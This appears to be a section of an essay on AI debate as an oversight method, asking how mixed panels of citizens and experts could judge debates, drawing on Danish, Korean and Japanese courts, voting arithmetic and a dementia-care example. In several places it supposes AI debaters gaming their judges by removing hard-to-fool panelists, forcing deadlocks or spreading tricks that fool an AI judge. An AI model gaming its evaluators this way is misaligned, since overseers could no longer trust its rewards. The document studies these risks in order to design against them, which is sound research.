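No published experiment appears to have compared how a panel of citizens, a panel of experts and a mixed panel judge the same AI debates. Michael and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues used human judges who were not serving as subject experts, and Elasky and colleagues used AI judges. The case for a mixed panel's accuracy therefore rests on calculations that assume how reliable the judges are, and on experiments with other kinds of judges.

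Questions about contested values are an even larger gap. Carro and colleagues left them out because a debate might change a judge's opinion without improving her judgment. They plan to study these questions separately, measuring qualities such as bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

For factual questions, the difficulty of the comparison would depend largely on which questions researchers choose. Suppose the assumed reliabilities are right and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. On ordinary questions, they would need about 1,300 panels of each kind to distinguish three experts (89.6% accurate) from an equal-vote mixed panel (86.0%). On questions where the experts share an error, about 30 of each would be enough, because the difference is much larger. Old mistakes such as the one about ulcers would not work, since today's doctors know the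 answer. Researchers could instead give a large set of questions to one group of experts, keep those that most of them got wrong, and use these in debates before panels that include different experts from the same field.

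## How could a mixed panel for AI debates be arranged?

Courts and citizens' assemblies combine citizens with professionals in several ways, which differ in who votes, when they vote, and whether the two groups' votes are counted together. How each arrangement would work for AI debates is inferred from its rules and from research on courts.

We can compare the possible arrangements using a single debate. A woman with dementia lives in a care home where an AI system talks to the residents. Her husband died two years ago, but she doesn't remember this and asks several times a day where he is. The debate is about whether the AI should tell her each time that he has died. One debater defends answer A, that it should comfort her and encourage her to talk about him instead. The other defends answer B, that it should gently tell her the truth whenever she asks.

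The panel has six citizens drawn by lot and three experts: a geriatrician, a dementia nurse and a psychologist. After reading the debate, all three experts favour A, because they have seen patients grieve as if for the first time. Two citizens agree. The other four favour B, because they think nobody should deceive a woman about her own marriage. These votes are invented, and real experts might well disagree with each other.

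### One bench with equal votes

If all nine members have one vote each, A wins by five votes to four. Japan's rule, which also requires the winning side to have at least one vote from each group, gives the same result. A simple majority vote is quick and always produces a verdict if nobody abstains. On factual questions, it also gives citizens a chance to correct an error the experts share.

However, experts who agree need the votes of only two of the six citizens to win. Suppose two-thirds of the public favour B and every expert favours A. A randomly drawn panel would still include at least two citizens who favour A about 65% of the time, so A would usually win. People who heard that a panel made up mostly of citizens had chosen A could easily assume that most of those citizens favoured A.

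During the discussion, two of the four citizens who favour B might change their minds, making the vote seven to two. The verdict would not show whether the nurse's account of her patients had persuaded them or they had deferred to her.

### A private ballot before the discussion

Members could write down their answer, their confidence and their main reason before anyone speaks. In Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), participants judged the lengths of lines while hearing other people give wrong answers. Those who had already written down their own answer followed the others less often.

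In the dementia case, the first ballot would show all three experts favouring A and the citizens favouring B by four to two. A second ballot after the discussion might show that two citizens had changed sides and no expert had. The organisers could not tell why from one debate, but if the same pattern appeared over several hundred debates, they would have reason to check whether experts were dominating the discussion.

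The ballot takes only a few minutes, though members may become more reluctant to abandon a written answer. AISI lists the effect of discussion before rating as an open research question, at least for AI outputs whose quality is in theory knowable. Pressure to agree seems more clearly harmful. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three identical AI judges to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop occurred in panels where the majority had started with a true background belief. A mixed panel could therefore finish with a second secret ballot and let members continue to disagree.

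### Concurrent majorities in Danish jury trials

In Denmark's most serious trials, jurors and judges used to decide guilt separately. At least eight of the twelve jurors had to vote for a conviction, and two of the three judges could then set it aside, according to the Danish justice ministry's note *Forholdet mellem grundlovens § 65, stk. 2, og en ordning om fælles votering* (2006). Danish lawyers called this the "double guarantee" because a conviction needed the support of both groups.

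A Danish reform proposed in 2006 had jurors and judges deliberate together but kept a separate voting threshold for each group. Danmarks Domstole's guide for lay judges, *Lægdommer* (2023), describes the current system. Six jurors and three judges deliberate together under the presiding judge, and a conviction needs the votes of at least four jurors and two judges. On appeal, nine jurors sit with three judges, and a conviction needs the votes of six jurors and two judges. The jurors vote first and the presiding judge last.

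Denmark's less serious contested trials have no such thresholds. On appeal, three professional judges and three lay judges vote as one group, so the three professionals can convict with the vote of only one lay judge. The Danish Ministry of Justice contrasts this with jury trials, where most jurors must agree.

The legal scholar Henrik Zahle argued that joint voting on guilt would violate the constitution's provision on juries. In 1875, a Danish commission had wanted judges to help decide guilt, but in a distinct role, because it thought jurors would lose responsibility if judges took part on the same terms. This concern deserves some weight, because Hans reports that conviction rates rose in France after the Vichy regime replaced the all-citizen jury with a mixed court, although she warns that other changes may explain the rise.

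In the dementia debate, concurrent majorities produce no verdict because A has all the experts but only two of the six citizens, while B has four citizens but no experts. Neither group can impose its answer, so each has a reason to persuade the other. Individual votes also have nearly equal power. Under the Danish thresholds, a citizen's vote is decisive in 40 of the 256 ways the other eight members can vote, and an expert's vote is decisive in 44.

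The price is frequent deadlock. Suppose again that citizens are right 60% of the time and experts 80%, or 20% on questions where the experts share an error. If everyone votes independently, the results on factual questions are:

| Questions and voting rule | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, equal votes | 86.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Ordinary, concurrent majorities | 48.8% | 1.9% | 49.4% |
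| Shared error, equal votes | 41.5% | 58.5% | – |
| Shared error, concurrent majorities | 5.7% | 16.1% | 78.3% |

Requiring concurrent majorities prevents most wrong verdicts but also many right ones. This could be worthwhile when a mistake would be serious and the organisers can wait.

Danish courts use a different rule for sentencing. The three judges together have as many votes as the six jurors, so each judge's vote counts twice. Under this rule, A would win by eight votes to four. A contested-value question is more like sentencing than like deciding guilt, so a panel that copied the thresholds for guilt would give its citizens more protection than Danish jurors have in sentencing.

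Jury trials also take a lot of work. Justitsministeriet's *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 1120*, a 2021–22 answer to a parliamentary committee, reproduces a question about exempting some violence and weapons cases because these resource-heavy trials had become more common.

### Korea's advisory jury

South Korea held its first jury trial in February 2008. Five, seven or nine jurors deliberate without the judge and report their verdict if they all agree. Otherwise, they must hear the judge's opinion before they vote by majority. The judge then makes the binding decision and, if it differs from the jury's verdict, must explain why in the written judgment.

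In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2013), Sangjoon Kim and colleagues found that judges agreed with juries in about 91% of trials during the first three years of Korea's jury system. When they disagreed, the jury had usually acquitted and the judge convicted. The American rate was only about three-quarters, but a Korean judge already knows the jury's verdict when she decides and must justify rejecting it, so she may accept some verdicts she would not have reached alone. The high rate could mean that juries influence judges, that both read the evidence similarly, or that judges influence juries that fail to agree at first.

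On a debate panel that followed this model, the citizens would recommend B by four to two, and the experts would then choose A and publish their reasons. The citizens could talk freely at first, and everyone could see that the experts had overruled them. But because these citizens were divided, under the Korean procedure they would have to hear the experts before voting, which would bring back some of the pressure to defer.

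The final verdict would be as competent as the experts, and the experts would keep their shared errors unless the citizens' reasons changed their minds. Two rounds of deliberation would also take longer than one. The greatest risk is losing public acceptance, since the survey experiment in Belgium found that ignoring a citizen panel's recommendations reduced political support.

### Citizens who decide after hearing experts

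In most citizens' assemblies, experts give evidence and answer questions but don't vote. In France's citizens' convention on the end of life, 184 people drawn by lot met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. They heard from doctors, philosophers and representatives of religions, and about three-quarters then supported some form of assisted dying.

In the dementia case, the citizens would choose B by four votes to two. The verdict would clearly be theirs, which should give it more authority on a question about values. The experts would also speak in front of both debaters, who could challenge a doubtful claim before the citizens relied on it.

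Experts can still influence the result without a vote. If two citizens defer to the geriatrician's testimony, A wins by four to two even though she has left the room. Citizens can also make technical mistakes that no voting expert is there to stop. Whoever invites the witnesses can influence the result too, by choosing people who agree with one another.

Denmark's consensus conferences, which the Danish Board of Technology began in 1987, reduced the organisers' control over the agenda. A lay panel of about fifteen people spent preparatory weekends writing the questions and helped choose the experts to answer them. An AI debate has a narrower subject, and the debaters have already set out the main arguments, so an hour of questions might be enough.

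### Experts on the facts, citizens on the values

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a stricter division of labour in *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967). Scientists on opposing sides of a public controversy would argue before other scientists, who would state the facts and leave the choice of policy to elected politicians. The proposal became known as the science court. A United States government task force developed it in the 1970s, but it was never established as an institution.

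The experts in the dementia case could be asked whether the woman's distress disappears once she has forgotten the bad news. In a similar study, *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (2014), Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez, Justin Feinstein and Daniel Tranel showed patients sad and happy films and found that the emotions continued after the patients had forgotten much of the films. This weakens the argument that telling her does no lasting harm because she will forget it. The citizens could then decide whether honesty is worth the harm. A would win for a good reason if the finding changed two votes, and B would win otherwise.

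Even here the experts would have to make judgments that affect the values. The study used films, so they would have to decide how much it shows about the death of a husband. Someone would also have to choose the questions the experts answer. If the organisers asked only about distress, the experts would never say whether residents come to distrust a carer who keeps avoiding their questions. And if the experts shared an error, it would enter every verdict unopposed, because citizens would have no vote on the facts.

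A panel could reduce these problems by letting the citizens write the factual questions after reading the debate. The experts would give separate answers and report their disagreements, and both debaters could respond. This proposal is an inference from the consensus conferences, and it would add at least one stage to each debate.

### What deference does to every arrangement

The results in the dementia case depend on whether two of the citizens who favour B defer to the experts before voting:

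| Arrangement | Nobody defers | Two citizens defer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | A, 5–4 | A, 7–2 |
| Private ballot, then equal votes | A, 5–4 | A, 7–2, with the first ballot on record |
| Concurrent majorities | No verdict | A, 4–2 among citizens and 3–0 among experts |
| Citizens advise, experts decide | A, against the citizens' advice | A, with the citizens' support |
| Citizens decide after hearing experts | B, 4–2 | A, 4–2 |
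| Experts settle facts, citizens settle values | B, 4–2 | A, 4–2 |

Once two citizens defer, every rule gives A, and the record of the vote suggests that most citizens wanted A. Only an earlier ballot would show that most did not. Any of the other arrangements can include a private ballot before the discussion, so it is probably the easiest protection to add.

### Choosing the experts, the chair and the record

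A developer that sells AI carers would have an interest in the verdict, so it should not choose the experts. Professional bodies and patients' groups could nominate people from several occupations, and the organisers could draw three of them by lot. The organisers would also have to decide in advance whether a man who cared for his mother through ten years of dementia counts as a lay member or an expert. He has no professional training but may know more about the question than the psychologist. Under concurrent majorities, this decision determines which group his vote counts in.

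AI debaters should probably not be able to reject panel members the way the parties to a Japanese trial can, because a trained debater could learn to remove the people who are hardest to fool.

The chair could be a trained facilitator with no vote and no professional interest in the subject, as in Ireland's convention of citizens and politicians. The chair could invite the citizens to speak first and insist on a formal vote. According to Danmarks Domstole, Danish courts often skip the vote when everyone seems to agree, as German courts do. On a debate panel, skipping it would make deference harder to detect.

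Every panel member should receive the same transcript at the same time. If experts bring in facts of their own, they should raise them with the debaters while the citizens are present.

Danish jury courts publish more about their disagreements than most mixed courts do. In the decision on guilt, they state how many judges and how many jurors voted each way, give reasons, and set out the minority's views. A debate panel could do the same without naming anybody, although a unanimous vote among the experts would reveal how each had voted. Debaters could also learn from the published reasons which arguments work on panels, so the organisers might publish them only after a training run is over.

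All of these proposals are inferences from the problems that researchers have found in courts.

### When the panel reaches no verdict

If a Danish jury court falls short of either threshold, it acquits. If its votes on a sentence are tied, the accused receives the milder one. Criminal law can break a deadlock this way because it presumes innocence and treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal.

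An AI debate has no accused to favour when the panel deadlocks. The organisers could let B win every deadlock on the ground that an AI should tell the truth by default, but that would favour one answer to the question under debate. They should therefore treat "no verdict" as a separate outcome and decide before the debate starts how to use it.

If the panel deadlocks during training, developers could discard the debate or give both debaters half the reward. But under either policy, a debater that expects to lose could aim for a deadlock by persuading just three of the six citizens or two of the three experts.

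Kenton and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing the reward according to the share of votes. A mixed panel could average the two groups' shares. Answer A has the votes of all the experts and a third of the citizens, so its debater would receive a reward of about 0.67 and the opponent about 0.33. This gives each group the same total weight, as in Danish sentencing, but it rewards an answer that most citizens reject.

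Organisers could also convene a new panel, just as American courts can retry a defendant after a jury fails to agree. But on a contested-value question, repetition favours whichever group is more united. If two-thirds of the public favour B and all experts favour A, each new panel has a 10% chance of choosing A and no chance of choosing B. Organisers who kept convening panels until one reached a decision would get A, after ten panels on average.

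A deployed AI carer cannot wait for ten panels when the woman asks where her husband is, so it would need a temporary rule, such as following wishes she expressed before she became ill. A deadlock may also mean that there is a better answer than the two assigned. For example, the AI could first ask what she remembers about her husband, and tell her about his death only if she asks directly whether he is alive. The organisers could ask both debaters to propose compromises like this, then put the proposals to the same panel.

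### Far more debates than panels can judge

Training raises a problem of scale that criminal courts do not have. Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps with 500 debates each, or 500,000 debates. About 15,000 Danes serve as lay judges, and each sits in an average of four cases a year. If they all judged AI debates instead, at the same rate and in groups of six, they could decide 10,000 debates a year, so the training run would take them 50 years.

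It would also be expensive. Danish lay judges receive 1,100 kroner a day, so six of them would cost 6,600 kroner a day. If they judged three debates a day, their pay would come to 1.1 billion kroner for the whole run, not including the experts' pay.

#### How little of a debate a judge must check

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. They define "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no items) a judge must read to decide correctly when the honest debater plays as well as possible.

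Cross-examination reduces how much the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a long calculation, and the opponent points to one step it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation consists of s simple logical operations, the judge reads about log₂ s bits to learn which operation the opponent challenged, and three more for that operation's two inputs and claimed result. The total is at most log₂ s + 3, so doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries can be enough for an input of a million bits.

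*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) applies a similar idea to calculations that depend on human judgment. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a fixed number of human judgments is enough, however long the reasoning. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful people could check. A mixed panel might supply those few judgments, deciding only the point on which the debaters disagree.

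These results reduce the work in each debate but not the number of debates. If every debate in the training run required just one human judgment, people would still have to make 500,000 judgments. People can also check a step incorrectly, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which analyses a person questioning a single AI model, includes the rate of these errors in its guarantees.

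Contested values are a deeper problem. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes that the question has a fixed right answer and that the debaters have unlimited ability. They leave the effect of consulting human values as an open problem. In the dementia case, both debaters might agree that the news will hurt the woman, that she will forget it, and that avoiding her question deceives her. They would still disagree about which of these matters most, and neither could point to a wrong step in the other's argument.

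#### Using panels to check an AI judge

It would be more practical for panels to check an AI judge that decides most of the debates, though this too is an inference, not an established practice. A random sample of 400 debates would be enough to estimate the AI judge's rate of agreement with the panels to within about five percentage points. At three debates a day, the sample would take 134 panel days.

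Panels could also judge the debates in which the AI judge has low confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automated judging, recommends accepting confident verdicts and escalating doubtful ones. But it found that some confident verdicts were wrong, and it warns against leaving consequential decisions to any automated judge alone. The panels would therefore also need to see some debates in which the AI judge had high confidence.

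The checks would have to continue throughout training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that human labels are often "offline", meaning they are produced in advance. Such labels cannot reveal a trick that the debaters learn later. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an AI judge may make similar errors across many questions, so a trick that works once may spread widely. A widespread trick would at least be easier to find. If it appeared in 5% of debates, a random sample of 100 would include at least one example more than 99% of the time, although the panel would still have to recognise it.

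Developers could also train the AI judge to predict the citizens' and experts' verdicts separately, using each group's verdict from the first private ballot. In the dementia case, it would then learn that the experts preferred A and most citizens preferred B, rather than only that the panel preferred A in its final verdict. When the two predictions differed on a new debate, the developers could send that debate to a panel.
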